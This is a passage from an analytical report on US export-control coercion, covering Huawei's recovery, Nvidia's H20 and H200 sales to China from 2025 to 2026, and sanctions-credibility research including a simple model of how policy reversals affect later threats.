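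In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, although both companies were under US restrictions. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, only 3 percent below its peak, and its profit, about 63 billion yuan, matched 2019's. In the first half of 2025 revenue grew by 4 percent, but profit fell by about a third as Huawei spent more on research.

Huawei also makes AI chips called Ascend, which compete with Nvidia's in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 of them that year, a small number by Nvidia's standards. Three months later Huawei announced new models for 2026, 2027 and 2028. By then BIS had warned companies around the world that using certain Ascend chips could break US export rules.

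Huawei lost about four years of growth, measured against its 2020 revenue. The loss was probably larger, because the company had been growing at 19 percent a year when BIS listed it. The restriction did serious damage, but its effect weakened as Huawei found substitutes.

ZTE, by contrast, paid for relief and still buys American chips, so a new cut-off would hurt it badly. Huawei had no such option, so it had every reason to spend heavily on replacing American suppliers. It was also far larger than ZTE and already had a chip design business, so it might have built its own supply chain anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that keeping a restriction in place can also weaken later threats, by making the target less dependent on what the United States can withhold.

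Huawei's case also complicates the calculation of a threat's effect, because L, the loss from the restriction, changed while the chance of removal stayed close to zero. L rose with the chip rules and fell with each licence. After Osaka, a firm that expected Trump to trade the listing away would have been wrong, and so would a firm that took the presumption of denial literally and expected no sales.

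Trade talks still affect which companies the listing covers. The Affiliates Rule briefly extended it to every company at least half owned by Huawei, but BIS suspended the rule in November 2025. The suspension was initially for a year and now runs until 10 January 2027.

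## Nvidia: H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia is the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. US export controls limit what it can sell, whereas they limited what ZTE and Huawei could buy. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, let them resume in exchange for a promised share of the revenue, and then cleared the much more powerful H200 on new terms. Nvidia publishes quarterly results, which makes it easier than in Huawei's case to compare what Washington allowed with what Chinese firms bought.

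### A chip built to fit the rules

The United States first restricted China's access to Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, in August 2022. The controls set limits on properties such as how many calculations a chip can do per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China that stayed under the limits, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the government changed the limits to cover those chips too, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

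Nvidia next designed the H20 explicitly to comply with the earlier curbs (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs (Correct)*, 2025). The chip complied by giving up computing speed, which made it a poor choice for training large models. But it kept the fast memory that is important for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each fragment of text it produces. Chinese firms bought many H20s, and Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue.

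### The letter of 9 April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. It did so in an is-informed letter, so it published no rule and gave no warning. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two, which made it hard for Nvidia to design another chip that avoided the controls. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

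Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about H20s ending up in Chinese supercomputers. BIS already restricted chips for that use, but a rule about how buyers use a chip is hard to enforce from Washington. One group that favoured the ban argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent had put H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the existing rule, and suspected the AI developer DeepSeek of doing the same. If the group was right, the threat of punishment for misuse had deterred neither company. The April letter replaced that threat with a restriction on the chip itself.

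Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20s it had made or ordered, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. It recovered $180 million of this in the following quarter by selling some of the stock outside China.

Nvidia's charge was more than twice the rough estimate of what the 2018 episode cost ZTE, even though ZTE had lied to investigators and Nvidia had designed its chip to meet the government's published limits. The government restricted the chip anyway. A supplier treated this way learns that following the rules does not protect it, which is a failure of assurance. The threat itself was credible, since Nvidia stopped shipping at once.

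Nvidia also gained from a reversal in May 2025, when the government announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had published in January. The rule would have required licences for Nvidia's data centre chips almost everywhere. The government promised a replacement, but Nvidia still did not know its scope or timing when it filed its annual report nine months later.

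### Licences in July, a price in August

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive H20 licences. This was just over three months after the letter, about as long as ZTE's ban had lasted. By then, administration officials were describing the ban as a bargaining chip in trade talks with China. The licence requirement stayed in place, but Nvidia could now expect its applications to be approved. According to its annual report, the first licences were granted in August.

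The same month, the administration announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was soon presenting the deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

The ZTE settlement had a signed agreement, a payment schedule and an escrow account, but no such terms were made public for the 15 percent deal. On Nvidia's earnings call on 27 August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned investors in a filing that any such request could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that had made no such deal. Nvidia evidently did not regard the legality of such a fee as settled.

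The government probably received little from the deal, if anything. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to late July, according to Fortune (2025), so it owed nothing when Kress spoke. The licences later brought in about $60 million of revenue in total, and a 15 percent share of that would have been about $9 million. Nvidia's total revenue that year was $215.9 billion. The annual report's account of the arrangement mentions no payment, but it confirms that officials wanted "15% or more" and that the government never published a rule codifying this.

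The reversal restored little of Nvidia's H20 business. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began, and it sold about 1 percent of that under all its H20 licences combined. On the November 2025 earnings call, Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to a Motley Fool (2025) transcript. She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, where the government was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

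A reversal can thus come too late to undo the effects of a restriction. The three-month ban gave Chinese buyers a reason to look for other suppliers and Beijing a reason to encourage them, and both reasons remained after the licences were granted. It is hard to say how much of the lost business the ban caused, because Beijing already wanted domestic chips before April 2025.

### Clearing the H200

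On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

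The President offered China the H200 eight months after the government had treated the H20 as too risky to sell without a licence. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the arithmetic used in AI. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one step behind the Blackwell chips that made up most of Nvidia's sales by then.

Banning the H20 and then approving the stronger H200 is hard to explain by a single view of which chips Chinese firms can safely have. A defender could argue that older chips become safe to sell as American chips improve. That could justify eventually clearing the H20, or even the H200, but it does not explain banning the weaker chip so soon before approving the stronger one. A foreign firm could have predicted the next decision better from the trade talks than from the chips' specifications.

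On 19 December, eleven days after the announcement, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS still had no rule under which it was likely to approve the application.

### The conditions of January 2026

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain processing and memory limits, as long as the exporter met several conditions. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes these conditions.

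The rule caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the number bought for use in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s worldwide, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to American users, so China could buy up to 850,000. Including AMD's MI325X, the other chip the policy was evidently meant for, the total would equal the computing power of about 890,000 H200s. American customers had largely moved on to newer chips, so CNAS did not expect the cap to rise much.

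CNAS estimated that this was more than twice the AI computing power that Chinese factories would produce in 2026. The estimate of Chinese production is very uncertain, because CNAS averaged two widely different forecasts and did not allow for a breakthrough in China's supply of high-speed memory.

Exporters must also certify that prohibited users, including military-linked firms, will not get access to the chips. They must describe how customers screen their own clients and name any remote users from countries of concern. CNAS doubted this would work, because a buyer can move chips to another owner once they are in China, and a Chinese cloud company is unlikely to report a client against its government's wishes. CNAS opposes the sales, but its doubts are reasonable, because BIS would be relying on reports from companies it cannot easily inspect.

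To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. This is hard to promise for newly made chips, because the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips, and these were already in short supply. It is easier to promise for H200s already in stock.

CNAS described the rule as a statement of current policy rather than a hard limit, because the administration can change it at any time or approve exports above the cap. Nvidia could therefore be allowed to sell more than the rule permitted, or lose the sales it did permit.

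### How the government collects the 25 percent

On 14 January, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. The tariff applies to chips sold to China because the BIS rule requires them to pass through the United States first.

TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan. Before Nvidia can send one to a Chinese customer, an independent laboratory in the United States has to check that the chip matches the licence application. The importer owes the 25% tariff when the chip arrives for this inspection, after which the chip goes to China. CNAS noted that, besides allowing the inspection, the detour through the United States might serve to get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

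This arrangement is much firmer than the 15 percent deal because it rests on a published rule and a signed proclamation, and US customs can collect the tariff without an agreement with Nvidia. But Nvidia also takes a new risk, because the tariff is due before anyone can be sure that Chinese customs will let the chip in.

Nvidia warned in its annual report that it might not be able to pass all or any of the tariff on to its customers. Any part it absorbs reduces an American company's profit on a sale that the US government has approved, whereas ZTE paid a fine for breaking the rules.

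### A slow start to deliveries

Nvidia said the first H200 licence came in February 2026 and covered "small amounts" for specific customers. When the company filed its annual report that month, it had earned nothing from the programme. It wrote that it could not offer a competitive data centre chip that both the US and Chinese governments would approve, and said it was effectively shut out of the Chinese market.

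Little changed in the first half of the year. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reported that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data centre revenue, or less than $890 million.

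By August, the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Even so, Nvidia told investors that month that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from selling AI data-centre processors to China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, 40 times its total licensed H20 revenue and about half its H20 sales in the quarter of the April 2025 letter. But H20s had made up a tenth of its revenue in that earlier quarter, and Nvidia had since grown so much that the new sales were only about 2 percent of the revenue it had forecast for the quarter.

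If customs valued those chips at their sale price, the tariff on them would have been about $600 million. The actual figure may differ because the price Nvidia declares on import need not match what the Chinese customer pays, and some of the chips may have passed through customs in an earlier quarter. Even so, the 25 percent arrangement probably raised far more in three months than the 15 percent deal could have raised over its full duration.

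### The records of 19 November 2026

The public did not know how many AI chips BIS had approved for sale to China until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence information that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

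The figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 and cover the period since December 2025. Some of the main numbers are:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested | 3,444,160 |
| Approved, in 21 applications | 879,868 |
| Approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Approved for Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Approved for Baidu | 43,000 |
| Approved for the carmaker BYD | 4,000 |

BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies had asked for. The approved total is within about 1 percent of CNAS's January estimate of the most that the rule would allow. The match could be partly luck, since CNAS used rough sales figures and counted in H200 equivalents, but it suggests that BIS approved nearly everything it could under the cap within four months of issuing the rule. BIS may have left the other requests unapproved more because of the size of the cap than because of caution about the buyers.

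Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that all four of the named companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. This is embarrassing for a policy meant to exclude military-linked users, though the timing makes it less so. The Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also complained, based on earlier public reports, that Nvidia's applications named intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

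EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the licence entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". That was the position in May, so it does not conflict with the deliveries Nvidia reported later. Because approved chips are not always shipped, the number approved shows how far Washington had relaxed the control but is a poor guide to how much computing power China gained.

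The release also shows how little outsiders could see of the licensing. In February investors read about a licence for small amounts. By mid-May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips, but the total became public only six months later. A Chinese company, an allied government or a member of Congress judging American policy by the public evidence in the summer of 2026 would have thought the control much tighter than it was.

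### Overseas data centres and Nvidia's halt

Chinese firms could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Mast released the records, BIS issued a 132-page rule to restrict this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries now have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need additional licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion.

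Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule took effect immediately, though companies with sales already in progress have 90 days to get the new licences. BIS said it wanted to stop firms from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The rule's stated aims also include making it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced AI models on American chips.

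That aim fits poorly with the January rule. A large Chinese company could still apply to buy H200s and train models on them in China, while the US government was making it harder for the same company to rent American chips in Malaysia. One argument for treating the two differently is that overseas data centres can hold Blackwell chips that Chinese firms are not allowed to buy.

The Treasury and Commerce departments were quarrelling in public by then. Bessent had accused Commerce of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Their reply addressed the charge of neglect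 but did not explain the timing of any restriction. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, but his remark was still a clear hint to foreign companies that diplomacy affects when the United States enforces its controls, especially as he left that day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Its forecast for the next quarter included no such shipments. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

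Several changes could have led Nvidia to stop. Huang, the main advocate of the H200 sales inside the company, had resigned the week before. Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy on the same day as the halt, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The difficulty of getting the chips into China would alone have been a good reason to send no more. Earlier in November, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

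The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Quarterly sales of $2.4 billion would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200, and sales in the previous quarter were even lower. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the figure is too high.

On 19 November 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping "despite receiving some licenses". In April 2025, by contrast, it had customers in China but no permission to supply them. The halt was not a reversal by the US government. Commerce was still defending its January rule the same day, saying that it imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. As of early December there was no report that shipments had resumed.

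The table lists each turn with the instrument behind it and the reason given at the time, or later where noted.

| Date | What happened | Legal instrument | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | H20 needs a licence for China | Is-informed letter | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers |
| July 2025 | Government assures Nvidia of H20 licences | None made public | Trade talks with China |
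| August 2025 | First H20 licences; government expects 15% of revenue | Individual licences; no rule for the 15% | A share of the proceeds for the government |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales for 25% | Social media announcement | American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers |
| 13 January 2026 | H200 moves from presumption of denial to case-by-case review | BIS rule | Commerce later cited the rule's added security conditions |
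| 14 January 2026 | 25% tariff on H200 and MI325X imports | Presidential proclamation | Carries out the 25% pledge, by CNAS's account |
| February 2026 | First H200 licence, for small amounts | Individual licence | None made public |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centres serving Chinese firms | BIS interim final rule | Stopping firms from evading controls by renting chips abroad |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping | None; company decision | None |

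## The view that each reversal weakens the next threat

A company or foreign ministry that Washington threatens cannot observe the government's resolve directly, so it has to guess whether officials will stand by the threat. The obvious evidence is how they treated earlier targets. On this view, a target that has watched the government drop its last restriction will expect it to drop the next one too. Schelling made a similar argument during the Cold War, warning that if the United States let one Soviet probe pass, bolder ones would follow elsewhere.

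Kleinberg's doctoral dissertation, *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (2008), opens with US policy toward China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The United States repeatedly threatened to withdraw China's normal trade terms unless it improved its human rights record. China refused, and the United States never followed through. A business group estimated that doing so could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. In May 1994 President Clinton stopped linking trade to human rights, and two years later the economist Dornbusch wrote that the world assumed the United States was "unwilling to back its interests". Kleinberg argued that when governments waver like this, they lose the easiest kind of success, in which the target gives way to the threat alone.

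### How far one reversal should shift beliefs

Suppose there are two kinds of government. A resolute one reverses 10 percent of its restrictions and a bargaining one reverses 70 percent. Observers start out 60 percent confident that they face the resolute kind.

In 100 hypothetical situations like this, the government is resolute in 60 and reverses in 6 of them. In the other 40 it is the bargaining kind, and it reverses in 28. So only 6 of the 34 reversals, about 18 percent, come from a resolute government. An observer who sees one reversal should therefore lower their confidence that the government is resolute from 60 to 18 percent. A second reversal should lower it to 3 percent.

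| | Chance that the government is resolute | Chance that it reverses its next restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reversal | 60% | 34% |
| After one | 18% | 59% |
| After two | 3% | 68% |

A target cares most about the last column, where the first reversal accounts for most of the increase. The second adds only nine points, and the figure can't exceed 70 percent, the rate for a bargaining government, however many reversals follow. Each reversal in this example weakens the next threat, but by less each time.

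A threat can also deter companies when the government has a reputation for reversing itself. In the earlier example, a company sees a 50 percent chance of a restriction, which would cost it 10 if it lasted and 1.5 if the government reversed it. The expected penalty is about 3.6 before any reversal, 2.5 after one and 2.1 after two. A company that stood to gain 2 from a forbidden sale would still hold back after two reversals, though only just. One that stood to gain 3 would go ahead after the first.

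These results depend mostly on the gap between the two rates of reversal. If a resolute government reversed 40 percent of the time and a bargaining one 50 percent, one reversal would lower confidence only from 60 to 55 percent. If the rates were equal, observers would learn nothing from a reversal. A resolute government may have good reasons to lift a restriction, for example because the target has paid a large penalty and replaced its management. If resolute governments lifted restrictions half the time in cases like ZTE's, confidence would fall only to 52 percent.

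The example also assumes that the government never changes and that each reversal is separate evidence. Elections weaken the first assumption, although Donald Trump was president for both the ZTE and Nvidia reversals. The second assumption is doubtful for the H20 and H200 because Trump cleared both chips within five months, during the same run of trade talks with China. Observers should probably treat those two decisions as weaker evidence than two independent reversals.

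### What happened after earlier threats

Political scientists have tested the argument on sanctions threats between governments. Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) examined whether targets' responses to American threats from 1971 to 2000 depended on how the United States had recently treated others that resisted. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to yield if the United States had recently backed down, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to yield if it had recently imposed sanctions.

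The two-government example would produce a similar imbalance. A reversal divides the odds that the government is resolute by seven, but a kept restriction only triples them, because even a bargaining government keeps some restrictions. After one reversal, the government would have to keep two restrictions in a row to restore its reputation. With other rates of reversal, a kept restriction could shift the odds more than a reversal does, so the match is suggestive at most.

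Kleinberg analysed 275 cases from the same three decades, in which 30 governments threatened 72 targets. The United States accounted for more than half of the cases. Targets gave way at least partly in 92 cases. In the other 183, the threatening government imposed sanctions 98 times and backed down 85 times, so targets that stood firm escaped sanctions nearly half the time.

Kleinberg scored each government from 0 to 1 on how consistently it had carried out earlier threats against defiant targets. With other factors at typical values, a government with an average score of 0.68 had a 29 percent chance of getting its way without imposing sanctions. For a government with a score of 0.86, one standard deviation higher, the chance was 38 percent. The link between record and success remained when she accounted for the large number of American cases.

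Threats that specified both the demand and the punishment had a 44 percent chance of success, compared with 29 percent for threats that were vague about either. Huawei's listing lacked this clarity because it didn't state how the company could get off the list.

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, also found that a government's record matters, though they focused mainly on other factors. They scored the threatening government's commitment to its past sanctions from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Among 280 threats that never led to sanctions, each extra point roughly doubled the odds of success, which would raise a 40 percent chance to 57 percent. They also used a three-point scale for how much the sanctions would hurt the target, and each extra point on it multiplied the odds almost sixfold. A good record seems to help, but the target's expected losses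 appear to matter more. This study and Kleinberg's used the same database of sanctions cases, so they are only partly independent.

All this evidence is correlational, and governments do not choose at random when to back down. Peksen and Peterson, writing for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2016), reported that the United States is less likely to impose sanctions on countries with wealthy allies, which can help offset the economic damage. If the United States mainly threatened such countries in some years, it would back down more often and its targets would resist more often in those years, even if none of them had studied its record.

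A bigger problem is that the research defines backing down as threatening a sanction and never imposing it. The United States did cut ZTE off for 89 days, and it did stop Nvidia's H20 sales. Both would probably count as threats carried out, which would improve the American record. The studies provide decent evidence that empty threats do harm, but they do not show that imposing a restriction and lifting it three months later does the same.

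### Whether bystanders take the hint

A reputation spreads only if governments that were not involved notice what happened and draw conclusions from it. In his dissertation, *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) looked for signs of this after American sanctions. He studied the target's regional neighbours and, where the sanctions punished human rights abuses, other governments with poor human rights records. If these governments had taken the sanctions as a warning, they might have voted with the United States more often at the United Nations, had less tense relations with it or treated their own citizens better.

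He found no substantial evidence of any of these effects. He suggested that his measures might have missed the signal, or that governments received but ignored it. Alternatively, some governments may have complied while others sided with the target, so that the two reactions cancelled out.

Peterson (2014), in *Taking the cue*, reported that when the United States sanctioned a country over human rights, other abusive governments that saw themselves as similar enough to the target improved their conduct, or at least did not let it get worse. Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, found that other countries exported fewer dual-use goods to states under relevant American sanctions. These goods have both civilian and military uses and make up much of what BIS controls.

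On balance, bystanders seem to react when the United States imposes sanctions, at least on matters close to their own conduct. But these studies don't establish whether bystanders also relax when it lifts sanctions, which is the question that matters for reversals.

### The critics of the ZTE deal

Critics called the ZTE reversal a dangerous precedent before Commerce had settled its terms. After Trump's first post in May 2018, a former senior Obama administration official told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that it set "a horrible precedent", because the White House should stay out of law enforcement. The newspaper added that such interventions could weaken the position of Treasury and Commerce officials in other cases. Two days after the post, 33 Senate Democrats wrote to Trump that bargaining over ZTE's punishment blurred the line between enforcement and ordinary trade decisions. The Wisconsin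 Project's *Letting ZTE Off the Hook, Again*, which quoted their letter, asked whether other companies might now see their penalties eased in trade deals.

Chuck Schumer, the top Democrat in the Senate, attacked the president's credibility, saying the deal proved that Trump "just shoots blanks" on China, as Thompson Hine reported. Marco Rubio instead objected that the deal would not protect Americans from espionage, though he accepted that it might stop ZTE from selling to Iran and North Korea. A person could agree with Rubio and still think the next American threat would be just as believable.

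In June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a measure to restore the ban. Rubio and the Democrat Mark Warner then wrote to Trump, urging him not to use the ban as a "bargaining chip" on unrelated matters (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner & Rubio Urge President Trump to Reinstate ZTE Ban*, 2018). BIS lifted the ban in July anyway, but the vote gave other companies some reason to worry that Congress might block their own deals with the president.

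Some people drew a different lesson from ZTE, about the severity of the punishment. Axios' *Trump's trade war* (2018) quoted Chris Johnson, a former CIA analyst of China, who said Commerce Secretary Ross could have chosen anything from "a handslap to breaking them as a company". China might have put up with a mild penalty, but it made ZTE a top priority in the trade talks once the ban halted the company's operations. Carlos Gutierrez, commerce secretary under George W. Bush, defended the final deal in an article posted by DGA Group (2018). He thought China would have retaliated against a prominent American company if the ban had put ZTE out of business. If they are right, other companies should doubt a threat to destroy them but could still believe a threat of a large fine.

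### Lobbying against compliance

Reversals may also give companies less reason to obey the rules. Ashley Craig, a partner at the law firm Venable, told Law360 that the administration could cause chaos in the market, even for companies that complied fully, if it never quite ruled out relief for violators. A company might even conclude that its money was better spent on lobbyists than on compliance staff.

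The earlier example shows when that would be true, taking the amounts as billions of dollars. Before any reversal, a company that improves its compliance enough to make a restriction ten percentage points less likely saves about $710 million on average. After two reversals it saves only about $420 million, because a restriction is less likely to last. Lobbying that makes a reversal ten points more likely saves about $425 million in either case. Compliance is clearly the better investment at first, but after two reversals lobbying is about as good.

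The price of relief can change whether compliance or lobbying is worth more. If relief costs $6 billion instead of $1.5 billion, the same ten points are worth about $730 million when they come from compliance and $200 million when they come from lobbying, even after two reversals. An expensive settlement like ZTE's therefore rewards lobbying much less than free relief would.

Nvidia fits this argument less neatly because it had no violation to avoid. But after the H20 ban and the H200 approval, other suppliers could fairly conclude that lobbying had helped Nvidia more than compliance had.

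### What a fee suggests about the security reason

Unlike a fine such as ZTE's, the 25 percent charge on H200 sales raises doubt about whether the government ever had a firm security reason for its ban. The charge does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military, so any danger from the sales remains after the government collects its share. If the sales are safe, it is hard to see why the government banned them. A foreign company could reasonably suspect that the government will lift the next control for a fee too.

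MassPoint, a law firm, made a related argument about anti-bribery and money-laundering law, warning that using such laws as leverage in trade negotiations threatened their credibility as law enforcement. Critics of the H200 decision have also raised objections that would stand even if it had no effect on later threats. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the January 2026 rule strategically incoherent and unenforceable. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* described the approval as the latest "pendulum swing" in chip controls, but its main concern was computing power. It put the US share of the world total at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

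The decision also had defenders. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the ban had been achieving what China wanted and noted that China would still not get Nvidia's best chips. A government that drops a control because it is backfiring is correcting a mistake, as even a resolute government should. The fee is harder to explain this way, though the government may simply have wanted the revenue.

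### From governments to companies

The statistical studies are mostly about governments, which face different risks from companies when threatened. Kleinberg found that threats succeeded 20 percent of the time when the demand concerned the target's military position or territory, and 38 percent of the time for other demands. A state may refuse such a demand because giving in would endanger its survival, whereas a company often risks more by resisting. ZTE could have survived the loss of its Iranian contracts but, by its own account, not a seven-year ban. A company in that position might give in to a threat it only half believes.

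Companies also have a less reliable record to learn from. Sanctions threats between governments are often public, but much of what BIS does is confidential. A Chinese company that followed the news about Huawei's licences in early 2021 could easily have overestimated the US government's resolve.

A large company's chances of relief also depend on its own government. ZTE got relief quickly because China's president raised its case with Trump, but a small distributor has little reason to expect the same help. If companies learn only from cases like their own, as Peterson's 2014 study found that governments do, the ZTE reversal may have weakened American threats mainly against large companies that Beijing values.

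Peterson's 2021 study comes closest to testing how companies respond. He argued that sanctions reduce dual-use exports because governments enforce their export controls more strictly and companies see more risk in the trade. But either change would lower total exports, so his figures cannot show how much of the drop came from companies' caution.

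## The view that offering relief makes threats work

A company deciding whether to give in to a threat compares the consequences of defying the government with those of obeying it. Critics of reversals worry that companies can now defy the government at too little risk. Defenders of negotiable enforcement are more worried that a company that expects punishment either way has no reason to obey. They think a government that lifts a restriction after getting what it asked for gives its next target a reason to concede.

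The company in the earlier example stood to gain 2 from a forbidden sale (G) and to lose 10 from a lasting restriction (L). Let p be the chance that it ends up under a lasting restriction if it makes the sale, and c the chance if it refrains. Leaving aside the cost of temporary restrictions, it does better to obey if

L(p − c) > G

With these values, the threat works only if p exceeds c by more than 20 percentage points. Relief for companies that have met the government's demands makes the threat more effective by lowering c, while relief for companies that have conceded nothing lowers p and weakens it. Critics and defenders of reversals are therefore partly arguing about different kinds of relief.

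### Why a strong government's promises are doubted

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argued that power makes a government's threats more believable but its promises less so. A strong government can easily threaten again, so the target suspects that one concession will lead to another demand. Suppose greater power raises p from 50 to 70 percent and c from 20 to 50 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 20, and the company no longer has a reason to obey, even though it finds the threat more believable.

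Cebul and colleagues proposed that governments build a reputation for restraint by keeping their bargains and not making further demands of targets that comply. They argued that a government could do this without weakening its threats.

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the underlying problem the "assurance dilemma". *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses Iran's nuclear programme to show how this dilemma can make even severe and believable threats fail. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book on coercion, describes a similar failure in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programme and admitted inspectors, but never made a full disclosure. Its leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

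Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment after it concedes. The government may have tied several demands to the same penalty, someone else may be able to punish the target, or the concession may reveal something that invites new threats. Chinese technology companies have grounds for all three fears. Huawei faced accusations over Iran and warnings about 5G while Trump was discussing it in trade talks. After ZTE settled with Commerce, the Senate voted to restore the ban on the company. ZTE's earlier admission that it had lied about disciplining staff had led to the original ban within six weeks, although BIS had already asked the questions that exposed the lie.

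### A survey about China's promises

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. They asked each person to imagine advising the US government in 2025, when China demands recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. In the scenario, China promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to pressure American forces if it refuses.

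The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether respondents read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to cause trouble if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in.

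On five-point scales, Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the promise about 0.2 points less credible. A record of restraint made the promise about 0.3 points more credible and had no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat. That record also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

Power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues noted that this could change if the target already believed the threat, since extra power would then add little to the threat's credibility. This may apply to a company like ZTE, which had known since 2016 that Washington could cut off its supplies.

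The experiment is good evidence that people treat threats and promises as separate matters, but the effects were modest, and the respondents were ordinary citizens asked about territory. It also tested restraint towards a country that had made a deal, so it does not show that a government can safely give relief to a target that has conceded nothing.

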